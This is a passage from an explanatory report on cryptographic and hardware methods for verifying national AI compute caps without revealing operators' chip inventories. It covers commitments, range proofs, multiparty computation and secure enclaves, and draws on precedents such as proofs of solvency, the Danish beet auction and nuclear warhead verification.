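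Suppose the key to China's declaration is split into five shares, any three of which can open the file. The United States and China hold one share each, and three neutral bodies hold one each. The United States could open the file with the help of two neutral bodies, and China could not stop them. If at least two of the neutral bodies refused, the file could not be opened without China's share. Requiring all five shares would give China a veto, but the file would become unreadable if anyone lost a share.

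The two methods require trust in different people. With a commitment, operators don't have to worry about a careless custodian, but the verifier depends on the declaring state to open the entries. Dividing the key removes that dependence, but operators have to trust that three custodians won't collude to read the entries.

A divided key works best alongside a commitment, because custodians can't tell whether an encrypted file contains a declaration or gibberish until they open it. If the state encrypts each site's entry and its salt together under a separate key, the custodians can open a few entries at random and check that they match the published root. Separate keys also let them open D's entry in a dispute without seeing A's.

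Even so, the encrypted file is a lasting risk, because anyone who copied it could keep it until enough shares leaked or someone found a way to break the encryption. It would not help them to keep a copy of the root, which at 256 bits is far too small to contain the declaration.

### Where sealing falls short

A state can seal a false entry. If D has 320,000 H100-equivalents and its government seals 100,000, the commitment only holds the government to that figure, and nothing in the tree ties the entry to real chips. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* acknowledges this limit, noting that the warhead-tracker team's earlier study covered only one element of warhead verification and left out others, such as on-site inspection.

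Sealing forces a dishonest state to choose its figures early. A government that heard inspectors were going to D could no longer correct D's entry the night before, so it would have to remove the extra 220,000 or let the inspectors find them.

Perry and Zhukov also think that states have good reason to seal accurate data. Both nuclear powers need reliable records of where their own warheads are, and keeping a second, false set would be risky. Operators also need to know where their chips are, for maintenance and accounting. But a government could cheat without keeping a second set of records if it changed a few lines when it sealed the declaration and left the operators' own records alone.

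A state may also refuse to open an entry, or say that it has lost the salt. Cankaya and colleagues note that under their scheme the data center would have to store its records for as long as the agreement requires, and a compute escrow would need the same rule. A refusal doesn't prove that the entry is false, since the two governments might be in a dispute over something else, but the verifier would have to treat it as a violation. Otherwise the state could refuse whenever the draw picked one of its five false entries, and the 68 percent chance of catching it would fall to zero.

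A state canntake back what it has disclosed, so if the agreement collapsed after a year of random openings, the inspectors would still know what they had seen at 59 of the state's 100 sites. Opening entries in small batches, with each side matching the other, would limit what either could gain by leaving the agreement. The disclosed information would also become less sensitive as operators replaced their chips, but customers' names would stay sensitive for longer, which is another reason to open the user field last.

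Sealing a data center's location protects less when the site is large. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that those with about 10,000 can probably be found. It gives no firm answer for sites with about 1,000 and suggests that those below 100 would be difficult to find. Sealing the address of operator A's largest data center would therefore achieve little, but its customers and exact chip count would still be worth sealing.

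A sealed map would protect the locations of small sites much better. Small sites are also the easiest for a state to omit, but it would have to omit many of them to hide a large amount of compute. Hiding operator F's 220,000 H100-equivalents would take 22 undeclared sites of 10,000 or 220 sites of 1,000. Finding any one of them would let the verifier demand that the state open the leaf for that location.

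## Proving that hidden inventories stay under a cap

Opening a sealed entry reveals it permanently. A zero-knowledge proof lets a state show that a statement about its sealed entries is true without opening any of them. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, notes that an EU regulation on digital identity wallets already names the technique. A wallet's owner could prove that they are over 18 without giving their date of birth. Similarly, a state under a compute cap would like to prove that its total is under the cap without revealing the total.

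*SoK* (Christ, Baldimtsi and colleagues, 2024) surveys proofs that a hidden number is within set limits and gives the three properties that define them. The prover is whoever holds the hidden data.

- Completeness: if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the verifier accepts the proof.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, even a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier.
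- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. The formal test is whether a program without the hidden data could produce a record that looks just like a real exchange. If it could, the real record can't be giving the data away.

Completeness here is a property of the proof, not of the declaration, so a proof can have all three properties even if the declaration leaves out operator F.

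### Commitments that add up

The hashes in an escrow can't be added up, so a cap proof usually relies on Pedersen commitments instead. To commit to a number x, the state picks a random number r and calculates

C = gˣ × hʳ

Here g and h are fixed public numbers, and the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime (or an equivalent system based on elliptic curves). Raising a number to a power is easy in such a system, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the result to the exponent. Multiplying two commitments adds their exponents:

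(gˣ¹ × hʳ¹) × (gˣ² × hʳ²) = gˣ¹⁺ˣ² × hʳ¹⁺ʳ²

The product is therefore a commitment to the sum of the two hidden numbers. For example, suppose the calculations use remainders after division by 23, with g = 2 and h = 3. Committing to 3 with r = 4 gives 2³ × 3⁴ = 648, which leaves a remainder of 4. Committing to 5 with r = 2 gives 12. The product of 4 and 12 is 48, which leaves a remainder of 2. Committing to 8 (3 + 5) with r = 6 (4 + 2) also gives 2.

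Numbers this small make cheating easy. Since 2⁸ leaves a remainder of 3, h is g to the eighth power, and a state that notices this can open the first commitment as 5 (with r = 1) instead of 3. Real systems use numbers of about 250 bits. The two governments would also have to choose g and h so that neither government knows how the two numbers are related. They could derive both from a public source such as the digits of π, which *Bulletproofs* (Bünz, Bootle and colleagues, 2018) mentions as a way to get random-looking parameters without trusting anyone.

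A Pedersen commitment hides its contents even from someone with unlimited computing power, because every possible x has some r that would give the same C. But someone with a large quantum computer could find the relation between g and h and then open old commitments falsely, although they still couldn't read anyone else's. Christ and colleagues describe proofs based on other mathematics that would probably withstand quantum computers, but even the short ones are roughly ten times as long.

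### The cap proof

Suppose the state publishes one commitment for each of operators A to E, containing 400,000, 250,000, 200,000, 100,000 and 50,000 H100-equivalents. The verifier multiplies the five commitments and gets a commitment to the total, 1,000,000, though it can't see that number. It then raises g to the power of the cap, 1,200,000, and divides the result by this product. This gives a commitment to the margin, 200,000.

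Because the verifier did the arithmetic itself, it knows that the hidden number is the cap minus the total. It only needs evidence that the number isn't negative, which a range proof provides. A range proof shows that a hidden number lies within a given interval, and the common method uses its binary digits:

1. The state writes the margin in binary. For 200,000 this is 110000110101000000, padded with zeros to 32 digits.
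2. It commits to the digits.
3. It proves that each digit b is 0 or 1. One way is to commit to a second number, a, and prove that a + b = 1 and a × b = 0. The product is zero only if one of them is zero, and then the other must be 1.
4. It proves that the digits, multiplied by their powers of two, add up to the margin.

Thirty-two binary digits can represent only whole numbers from 0 to 4,294,967,295. If the state really had 1,220,000 H100-equivalents, the margin would be −20,000. Exponents in this arithmetic wrap around like the hours on a clock, so −20,000 would become a positive number with about 76 decimal digits. That number wouldn't fit into 32 binary digits, so the state couldn't produce a valid proof.

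In the original form of these proofs, the verifier sends random challenges and the prover answers them. A standard shortcut replaces the challenges with a hash of everything exchanged so far, so the state can publish a single string that anyone can check. That hash should include the date and the cap, or the state might reuse last quarter's proof. Gopalakrishna tested this kind of protection in a system where AI agents prove that a client's order is within a limit. The system rejected a valid proof when someone attached it to a different order.

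These proofs take little storage or computation. Bünz and colleagues designed Bulletproofs, a type of range proof whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of digits. Gopalakrishna measured a 32-digit Bulletproof at 608 bytes, and one processor core took 6.2 milliseconds to make it and 1.0 millisecond to check it. A simpler method that proves each digit separately needed 28 kilobytes, and took about three-quarters of a second to make the proof and about the same to check it.

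### Negative chips

Proving that the margin isn't negative is not enough, because a negative entry for one site can offset chips at another. Suppose D really has 320,000 H100-equivalents and the state commits to that figure, but enters −170,000 for E instead of 50,000. The five entries again add up to 1,000,000, so the margin proof succeeds. Inspectors who opened D's entry and counted its chips would find the entry accurate.

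Poelstra (2018), one of the designers of Bulletproofs, describes the same trick with hidden payments. Someone puts no money into a transaction, takes out one bitcoin and one negative bitcoin, and throws the negative one away. The remedy is a range proof for every entry as well as for the margin. With five operators, that makes six proofs, which would take 3,648 bytes separately. Bulletproofs can be combined into a single proof, which would take 800 bytes according to the formula for their length.

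Whoever makes the range proof for an entry has to know the entry and its r. The margin proof requires only the total and the sum of the five r's. A government that collects all the returns can therefore make both kinds of proof. The verifier needs only the commitments, the cap, g and h to check them. If the government tells E its r, E can also check that the published commitment contains 50,000. Operators that didn't want their own government to see their figures could make their own range proofs, but they would have to compute the margin proof jointly.

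The published material shows that the state is under its cap and that its list has five entries. The state could hide the number of operators by adding a few entries of zero. Because the state publishes no total, D's rivals could not use differencing and would learn nothing about D's expansion.

The verifier gets no early warning that the total is nearing the cap, as with a band that says only "within the cap". The parties could agree on a second threshold, say 1,100,000, and have the state declare and prove which side of it the total is on. They would have to fix the thresholds in advance, because a verifier free to choose a new one after each answer could halve the possible range each time and find the exact total with about 20 questions.

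Operators can also commit to physical chip counts. Epoch AI rates a GB300 at about 2.5 H100-equivalents, or 25 tenths. Raising a commitment to the 25th power multiplies its hidden number by 25, so the verifier can convert a hidden count of GB300s into tenths of an H100-equivalent. Each operator would have to commit to a count for every chip model, including zeros, because otherwise the list of commitments would show which models it owned.

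### Other statements about the list

The same tools can prove that no site exceeds a limit. For each site, the verifier subtracts the hidden count from the limit, and the state proves that the result isn't negative. A combined Bulletproof for 50 sites would still be under 1 kilobyte.

A state can also prove that its books balance from one quarter to the next, which a custodian's inspectors would check from open figures. In the custodian example, D's closing stock should have been 155,000. The verifier multiplies the commitments for the opening stock and the receipts, then divides by those for the retirements and the closing stock. If the books balance, the hidden numbers cancel and only hʳ is left, for some r that the state knows. The state proves that it knows r with a method named after the cryptographer Claus Schnorr. In the small example, where h = 3 and exponents wrap around at 11, suppose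 r is 6, so that hʳ leaves a remainder of 16:

1. The state picks a random number, 5, and sends 3⁵, which leaves 13.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, 2.
3. The state answers with 5 + 2 × 6 = 17, which wraps around to 6.
4. The verifier checks that 3⁶ equals 13 × 16². Both leave 16.

The random 5 hides r in the answer. A state that didn't know r could prepare an answer to only one challenge, which it would have to guess in advance, because anyone could calculate r from the answers to two different challenges to the same first message. With 250-bit numbers, the chance of guessing correctly is negligible. If D's closing stock were really 152,000, some power of g would be left over and the state couldn't answer.

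Ruling out duplicate serial numbers requires a more general kind of proof. Suppose a supplier has told the verifier that it delivered 100,000 chips to D, and D has moved 10,000 of them to a secret site. D could list 10,000 of the remaining serial numbers twice, and its count would still match the deliveries. To rule this out, D would prove that a second hidden list contains the same serial numbers, each larger than the one before. Bünz and colleagues describe how to sort hidden lists within a proof, and suggest using this for voting and solvency checks. The work grows somewhat faster than the length of the list, and a million chips would require at least tens of millions of elementary steps.

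That is roughly the scale of the warhead tracker, whose proofs cover about 23 million elementary conditions. When a warhead's record changes, the owner proves that the new record follows from the old one under the treaty's rules, including the permitted sites, travel times and order of operations. Perry and Zhukov found that one such proof took about 4 minutes of preparation and 33 minutes of computing. The proof was 384 bytes long, and the other side could check it in 23 milliseconds. At 10,000 updates a day, the owner would need about 260 of their test machines running continuously, which a nuclear power could afford. Much of the computing comes from the American and Russian hash functions. Poseidon, a newer function designed for such proofs, would reduce one basic step from about 826,000 conditions to 4,050, but both governments would have to trust it.

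Perry and Zhukov's type of proof also needs a trusted setup, in which someone generates public parameters from secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. The two governments could generate the parameters jointly, so that forgery would require both of their secrets. Bulletproofs don't need a trusted setup.

Software mistakes are a more ordinary risk. In *SoK*, Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues studied vulnerabilities in working systems of this general type and objected to the common view that such systems are "just math". The verifier can write its own checking program, but that won't help if the conditions misstate the treaty's rules. If someone forgot the condition that counts can't be negative, both sides' software would accept the −170,000.

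### Proofs of solvency

Cryptocurrency exchanges provide the closest working precedent. An exchange holds its customers' coins and is solvent if those coins cover what it owes. Customers of Mt. Gox and FTX, which collapsed in 2014 and 2022, found out too late that the exchanges were insolvent. An exchange doesn't want to publish its customers' balances, just as a state doesn't want to publish its operators' chip inventories.

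The Provisions protocol of 2015 works much like the cap proof. As *A ZK-SNARK based Proof of Assets Protocol for Bitcoin Exchanges* (2022) explains, a Bitcoin exchange publishes Pedersen commitments to its assets and to each customer's balance, then proves that its assets minus its liabilities is zero or more. Range proofs stop it from inventing accounts with negative balances to reduce its apparent debts. Bünz and colleagues put the full proof for an exchange with 2 million customers at almost 18 gigabytes, including more than 13 gigabytes of range proofs. They expected Bulletproofs to shrink the range proofs to less than 2 kilobytes and the full proof to about 62 megabytes, mostly one commitment per customer. At the speed Gopalakrishna measured for 64-digit proofs, a single processor core would take about six and a half hours to make 2 million of them and an hour to check them. The proofs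 for a compute declaration with a few thousand sites would take under a minute.

These proofs have been weakest in their inputs. After FTX's bankruptcy, several firms published lists of their cryptocurrency addresses as proof of reserves. *Assessing the Solvency of Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2023) objects that such a list omits the firm's debts and doesn't prove that the firm controls the addresses. Even a firm that proves control might have borrowed the coins from another firm for the day. Provisions has an optional check against exchanges counting the same coins, but a proof still covers only the moment when the firm makes it. Similarly, if the agreement counted chips by use, a state could let foreign clients' leases lapse just before the declaration date and renew them the day after.

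An exchange can also leave customers out of its proof. The main safeguard is that each customer can check whether their balance is included. If 1 percent of customers check and the exchange omits 100 accounts at random, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one omitted customer notices. The exchange could lower that chance by omitting dormant accounts. Few people may check, because the procedure is hard for ordinary users, according to *LPOR* (2026). That paper proposes publishing a readable list of disguised balances so that customers can do the simple checks and auditors can do the difficult ones.

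Governments would have no trouble with the technical checks, but the safeguard against omission would be weaker for compute than for customer balances. A customer whose balance is missing could lose money and so has good reason to complain, whereas Operator F would probably have agreed to let the state hide its chips.

### Warheads and flat gray images

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston applied zero-knowledge proofs to physical objects. Before a warhead is dismantled, an inspector wants to know that it is genuine, but the host can't reveal its design. The inspector therefore compares it with a reference warhead that both sides accept as real.

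*ZKPs* (2020) explains the method in terms of photographic film. Radiation passing through a warhead would normally leave an image of its interior on the film. The host first secretly exposes the film to the inverse of that image, and the test then adds the positive image. If the warhead matches, the two images cancel and the film comes out flat gray, so the inspector learns nothing about the design.

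The host could try to prepare a film that makes a fake warhead come out gray. To prevent this, the host must supply two sealed films, and the inspector randomly chooses which one goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the one being tested. A film made for the fake would end up behind the reference half the time and show a pattern. After ten rounds, a cheating host would have less than one chance in 1,000 of escaping detection.

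*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes a version that researchers later built. It used neutrons and detectors filled with tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles, which avoids electronics that either side might tamper with. The system could tell whether two objects matched, but it was tested on arrangements of metal cubes rather than warheads. Other teams have since proposed variants based on how particular atoms absorb neutrons. Perry and Zhukov caution that physical methods often need special equipment and rely on a limited, one-time measurement, so they can't track a stockpile over the years.

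The warhead test's one advantage over the cap proof is that it measures a real object. It would be hard to use in a data center because the secrets are different. Operator D wouldn't much mind an inspector seeing what an Nvidia rack looks like. It wants to hide how many racks it has, and comparing one rack with another doesn't conceal that.

### A cap on computing done

An agreement might limit the use of chips instead of their number. Suppose no training run may use more than 100 million H100-hours. If A's holding consisted of 400,000 actual H100s, it could reach that limit in just over 10 days, and E, with 50,000, could reach it in about 12 weeks. Either could break the rule while the state stayed well within a cap on chips.

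To prove compliance, the state would need a registry like those used in compute accounting, listing each job's chip-hours and whether the job was training. It would also need commitments to the model weights at the start and end of each run. Without those, the state could split a run of 150 million chip-hours in two by stopping halfway and continuing from the saved weights under another name.

The arithmetic would be no harder than before. Raising the commitment to A's chip count to the 720th power, for the 720 hours in 30 days, gives a commitment to A's 288 million chip-hours for the month. The state can prove that the hidden chip-hours of all A's jobs, plus idle time, add up to this total and that each training run is below the limit.

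It is much harder to prove that a job recorded as answering customers' queries wasn't really training. In principle a zero-knowledge proof can cover the whole computation, but Gopalakrishna reported in August 2026 that the best systems take about 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter language model produced a single answer. At that rate, proving a million answers a day would require more than 10,000 machines. Training is more demanding still, because it runs the model on vast numbers of examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights.

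Gopalakrishna is concerned with software that has to respond within a second, whereas an arms control verifier could wait overnight and ask for proofs of a random sample of answers. Proving a hundred answers would take 25 machine-hours. The proofs would show that the declared model had produced those answers, but not that the chips had done nothing else in the remaining time.

Proposals for verifying AI agreements therefore rely mainly on other methods, such as re-running parts of declared jobs. Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems with partial re-runs. A data center might design code and data to deceive them, and the same model can give slightly different results on the same input. The verifier also has to estimate how quickly the chips could have done the declared work. Otherwise, an operator could claim 50 million chip-hours for a job that needed 30 million and secretly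 use the other 20 million. Baker and colleagues expect states could circumvent the technical methods until research makes substantial progress.

Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the chips physically so that there is less to prove. Each group of, say, 128 chips would have fast internal connections but very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to customers, but not the volume of data that chips exchange when they train a large model together. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not to the code.

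### Committed numbers and real chips

Like an escrow, a cap proof covers only the numbers inside the commitments. If the state commits to 100,000 for D instead of the true 320,000, every range proof will still succeed. Gopalakrishna sees the same limitation in his own system and considers it more serious than the computation needed for proving. He tried to address it by having secure hardware certify which program read the figure, but has so far tested this only with a simulated certifying authority.

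Exchanges can prove their assets more easily than their debts, because bitcoins are recorded on a public ledger and an exchange can show that it controls them. AI chips have no public ledger, so a compute declaration is closer to the exchange's list of debts, which outsiders can trust only if someone checks the entries.

Unlike a bare total, the proof lets inspectors check individual entries. If the state used 100,000 for D in the total, it can't later open D's entry and show the accurate 320,000, because the cap proof used the same commitment. Inspectors can therefore test a random sample of entries, as in an escrow, without anyone disclosing the national total.

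The calculation cannot detect that Operator F is missing, because five commitments multiply just as well as six. If each entry also committed the operator to a location, the verifier could still challenge a suspected site, as in the escrow for North Korea.

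## Computing a total from figures nobody shares

A government that has collected every operator's return can make a cap proof by itself. But operators A to E might refuse to show their figures even to their own government, or several states might agree on a joint cap without wanting to tell each other their totals.

Secure multiparty computation is a protocol that lets several parties compute a result from their private inputs without showing the inputs to each other. Unlike in a zero-knowledge proof, where the prover knows all the hidden data, no single party knows all the inputs. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* (Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues) describes the aim as matching what a trusted party would do if it received every input privately and announced only the answer. The protocol would in effect do a custodian's calculations, but it would not replace the custodian's inspectors.

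### Splitting five holdings among three servers

The simplest method is additive sharing. Suppose the declaring state, the verifier and a neutral body each run a server. Each operator picks two random numbers below 10,000,000, then chooses a third so that dividing the sum of all three by 10,000,000 leaves a remainder equal to its holding. It then sends each server a different one of the three numbers, called a share.

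| Operator | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7,318,204 | 5,902,671 | 7,179,125 | 400,000 |
| B | 1,046,533 | 8,271,940 | 931,527 | 250,000 |
| C | 4,660,718 | 3,115,082 | 2,424,200 | 200,000 |
| D | 9,203,447 | 2,748,356 | 8,148,197 | 100,000 |
| E | 2,581,960 | 6,437,215 | 1,030,825 | 50,000 |
| Sum (remainder) | 4,810,862 | 6,475,264 | 9,713,874 | 1,000,000 |

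Each server adds up its own column and announces the remainder. The three remainders add up to 21,000,000, which leaves a remainder of 1,000,000, the state's total.

Server 1 learns nothing about A's holding from its share, because 7,318,204 would be just as likely if A had no chips. Servers 1 and 2 can combine their shares to get 3,220,875, but A's holding could still be any number, depending on the third share. All three servers would have to collude to read the holding. However, any one of them can block the result by switching off.

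### Releasing only a yes or no

The servers can also keep the total secret and release only whether it is within the cap of 1,200,000. This is harder because comparing the total with the cap involves multiplying hidden numbers. Each server can add shares on its own, but the servers have to exchange messages to multiply.

Bogetoft and colleagues use the fact that one binary digit can settle a comparison. The servers take 2³², add the cap and subtract the total, all in shares. If the total is 1,000,000, the result is 4,295,167,296, and its 33rd binary digit from the right is 1. If the total is 1,220,000, the result falls just below 2³² and that digit is 0. The servers extract the digit as follows:

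1. They jointly create a random number, much longer than the figures, and hold each of its binary digits only in shares.
2. They subtract it from the hidden result and open the difference, which looks random to everyone.
3. Adding the random number back would restore the hidden result. The servers carry out that addition on the shared digits, but only far enough to find the 33rd digit.
4. They open that digit and nothing else.

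The shares need a larger range of numbers than in the table above. Bogetoft and colleagues compared 32-bit figures using a 65-bit prime number where the table uses 10,000,000. With some optimization, a comparison took fewer than ten rounds of messages.

Multiplication also limits how many servers can collude without exposing the inputs. Their system split each number the way Shamir's method splits a key, so each server held one point on a secret straight line. Multiplying two lines gives a parabola, which three servers have just enough points to recover. If the original numbers had been on parabolas, recovering the product would have taken five servers. With three servers, therefore, no single server can work out the inputs, but any two can by combining their points. Other protocols keep the inputs secret unless every server colludes, but they need slower cryptography.

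### When a server or an operator cheats

An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious party may also send false messages. Protecting only against honest-but-curious parties would be inadequate for a compute cap. If the state had 1,220,000 H100-equivalents, the server run by its government could subtract 20,000 from its column before announcing the sum, and the total would be exactly 1,200,000.

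Pedersen commitments can prevent this when the servers publish the total. Each operator commits to its three shares and sends each server the random number used to commit to that server's share. Anyone can multiply an operator's three commitments to get a commitment to its holding. The shares then have to be about 250 bits long to fit the arithmetic of the commitments. Server 1 has to announce a sum that opens the product of the five commitments to the shares it received, so it can't drop 20,000 without being detected.

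If the output is only a yes or no, the servers can't publish their sums. A common remedy is to give every hidden number a check value, which is the number multiplied by a secret key split among the servers. A server that subtracted 20,000 from its sum would also have to subtract 20,000 times the key from its check value, and it has only its own share of the key. It can still make the computation fail, but it has almost no chance of producing a false answer.

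Commitments also bind the operators, as they do in a cap proof, so D can't change its figure to learn about the others. Without them, D could ask for repeated runs with different inputs. If the answer was yes for 300,000 and no for 300,001, D would know that the other four operators held 900,000 in total.

### Beets, wages and tax records

Danish farmers were the first to use this kind of computation in practice on a large scale. Danisco, the country's only sugar-beet processor, bought from several thousand farmers under contracts that gave each the right to deliver a certain amount. After the European Union cut its support for the crop, the farmers needed a national auction to trade these contracts. Their bids would show how productive they were, which Danisco could have used when negotiating what it paid them. But the farmers couldn't hold the auction without Danisco, because it administered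 the contracts.

Danisco, the growers' association and a research project therefore ran one server each, and the three servers jointly found the price at which supply matched demand. On January 14, 2008, they processed bids from 1,229 farmers on three ordinary laptops. Each bid covered 4,000 possible prices, so the input came to about 9 million numbers, but finding the price took only about 12 secure comparisons. About 25,000 tons of production rights changed hands. *The Crypto-democracy and the Trustworthy* (2014) says the event took roughly half an hour, although Bogetoft and colleagues didn't time the live auction, only test runs with random bids on the same equipment.

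The project assumed honest-but-curious servers, since none of the three organizations seriously suspected the others of sabotage. They wanted to avoid holding the data. Paying a consultancy to hold it would have been very expensive, and they would still have had to agree on its security rules.

Boston had a similar problem when the city's Women's Workforce Council wanted to measure pay gaps. At first nobody would risk receiving employers' raw salary data. *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*, by Lapets, Jansen and colleagues, describes a simpler design in which the council and Boston University split the work. Each company's web browser added random numbers to its salary totals, sent the disguised totals to the university, and encrypted the random numbers so that only the council could read them. The university added up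 the disguised totals, and the council subtracted the sum of the random numbers to get the real total. The council and the university could have recovered every company's figures if they had worked together to do so.

In 2017 the computation covered 166,705 employees at 114 companies, about 16 percent of the Greater Boston workforce. White women earned 75 cents for every dollar a white man earned, Asian women 71, Black women 52 and Hispanic women 49. The gender gap was larger than federal statisticians had estimated. The council has since repeated the computation, and Boston University's *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023) reports a much smaller gap. Massachusetts has also adopted the technology for companies legally required to report pay data, according to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts*. The state's use of it is a closer precedent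 for compulsory chip reporting than a voluntary survey is.

Estonia used the method in 2015 to link two government databases. Universities suspected that computing students were dropping out because companies hired them too early, but tax secrecy law kept researchers from simply matching students to their earnings. *Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes how two government computing agencies and the software company Cybernetica each hosted a server, and the servers matched over 10 million tax records with more than 600,000 education records. The researchers also ran a conventional version of the study, which lost between 10 and 30 percent of the sample, depending on the group, because it left out people in groups smaller than three.

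After a long review, Estonia's data protection authority concluded that the system went beyond what the law required, but the tax board still audited the code. The *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023) describes the project as one of the first important precedents for the technique. A similar ruling might let an EU member state contribute to an international total despite the secrecy clause that covers its data centers' returns, but no regulator has considered the question.

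A version of the Estonian design could also help find missing operators. Chip suppliers could enter the serial numbers of chips they had sold into a country, operators could enter those of chips they held, and the servers could release only the number of chips sold but not declared. Operator F's 220,000 H100-equivalents would be counted if they came from a participating supplier, but smuggled chips would not.

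The example with the most contributors comes from web browsers. In Prio, a system two Stanford researchers published in 2017, each browser splits its answer to a question such as "did this feature crash?" between two servers. It also sends a short proof that the answer is a permitted value, so one faulty or hostile browser can't report a million crashes. Mozilla began testing Prio in Firefox in 2018. A compute total would need such proofs far more, because with only five inputs, one absurd figure would ruin the result.

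The Danish, Boston and Estonian systems all assumed honest-but-curious servers. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a prototype, evaluated with banks, that withstood malicious servers while processing 2,500 records. That is more than enough for a country's operators, but rival governments would put much more effort into cheating than a bank's business partners would.

### Letting a sealed machine do the arithmetic

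The other approach is to let one machine see all the figures and stop everyone from looking inside it. Confidential computing does this with an enclave, a protected environment inside an ordinary-looking computer. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how it works:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the processor, which derives a private signing key from them, and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
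2. Each time the enclave starts, the processor creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The company that owns the computer can't read it.
3. The processor signs a hash of the software it is running. This is an attestation, a digitally signed statement by a chip about its identity or state.
4. Users check the signature and compare the hash with that of the program they agreed on. They send their data only if the two match.

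In the standard illustration, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their fortunes. They agree on a program that compares the two numbers, reports who is richer and deletes everything. For the five operators, the program would add five numbers and report whether the sum exceeded 1,200,000. It would be short enough for each operator to read in full.

The operators would still need to rebuild the surrounding software, such as the operating system, from its public source code, or trust somebody who had. Otherwise they would learn from the hash only that the enclave was running some fixed program. They would have to trust the processor's manufacturer for the lowest layer of software, which is secret.

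Trask and colleagues say an enclave's secrecy holds unless the cloud company and the manufacturer collude. That is reassuring for two American companies that want to hide data from each other, but it would reassure China much less if both the cloud and the processor were American. Researchers have broken earlier enclaves, for instance by inducing faults or measuring side effects of the computation. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced states, and a chip's security depends heavily on how well it can protect its signing key.

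### The enclave pilots

In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute), Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined tested whether two organizations could share an enclave. The institute wanted to test AI models without showing companies its questions, and a company wouldn't want to hand over its model. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which used harmless substitutes. GPT-2, an old public model, replaced the company's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced the institute's questions.

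With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the computation. The pilot provides little evidence about whether an enclave would protect a real secret, but it suggests that agreeing on the program would take longer than running it.

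Tests with real secrets followed two years later. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model, in an enclave on Google's cloud. One group used unreleased questions from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the questions or answers.

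The technical report on the 2026 test acknowledges three gaps. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of it. They also couldn't rebuild one layer of the system independently, and they relied on a Google service to check the attestation. Evaluators who had no dispute with Google accepted this, but a foreign government might not. A compute total would avoid the first problem, because adding five numbers involves no trade secrets, but the other two would remain.

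### A computer that both governments inspect

Rival states could depend less on a chipmaker by guarding the machine themselves. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters of computers that both sides can physically secure, and list building them as an unsolved challenge in AI verification. Scher and Thiergart describe a data center that all parties trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order". In both proposals, these facilities would mainly re-run samples of declared AI work, which requires AI chips and exposes model weights.

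Adding up an inventory would need only one cheap computer. The two governments could buy several at random from ordinary shops, take some apart to look for tampering, and put another in a room that neither side could enter alone. Operators would deliver encrypted figures, and the computer, which would have no network connection, would display the total on a screen. Afterward the governments could destroy the computer together.

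Limiting the machine's answer also limits how much it can leak if inspectors miss hidden code. A machine that can display only "within the cap" or "over the cap" once a quarter can reveal at most one bit per quarter through that display. The guards would still have to block other routes, such as radio signals. A machine that released a list of sites for inspection would be more useful to a verifier, but hidden code could encode far more information in the choice of sites.

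Bogetoft and colleagues object to relying on secure hardware because, even if nobody can break into it, one component still holds every input in readable form, and somebody has to install, update and administer it. A single-use computer avoids the updates and backups, but it still holds all the readable inputs. In multiparty computation, no single component does, so stealing one would not expose them all.

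| | Multiparty computation | Enclave | Jointly inspected computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where all the figures come together | Nowhere, unless enough servers collude | In encrypted memory | In an ordinary computer under guard |
| Speed | Slower, sometimes by hundreds of times | Close to normal | Normal |
| Main difficulty | Specialized protocols and several independent hosts | Checking the software and the attestation | Hardware inspection and continuous guarding |
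| What operators must trust | That too few servers collude | The chipmaker, and the security of its chips | The joint inspection and the guards |

The two methods differ greatly in speed, at least in principle. *The Crypto-democracy and the Trustworthy* cites a private medical computation from more than a decade ago that ran about 720 times slower than the ordinary version. For enclaves, Trask and colleagues give an overhead below 5 percent, but that figure comes from Nvidia rather than from their own test. Either method would total five operators' figures almost at once. Speed would matter more for matching millions of serial numbers, but the Estonian project handled a similar number of records.

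Multiparty computation seems the better choice for a total covering the United States and China because each government could run its own server on hardware it trusts. An enclave would suit operators in one country who trust the same chipmaker. A jointly inspected computer makes most sense if the two governments need one anyway to re-run AI work.

### The answer and the inputs

All these methods hide the inputs, but a total computed in secret is as open to subtraction and differencing as any other published total. Publishing only whether the total exceeds a limit reveals much less. If the limit were 1,200,000 and the answer were no, A, B, C and D could pool their figures, which come to 950,000, and learn only that E had no more than 250,000.

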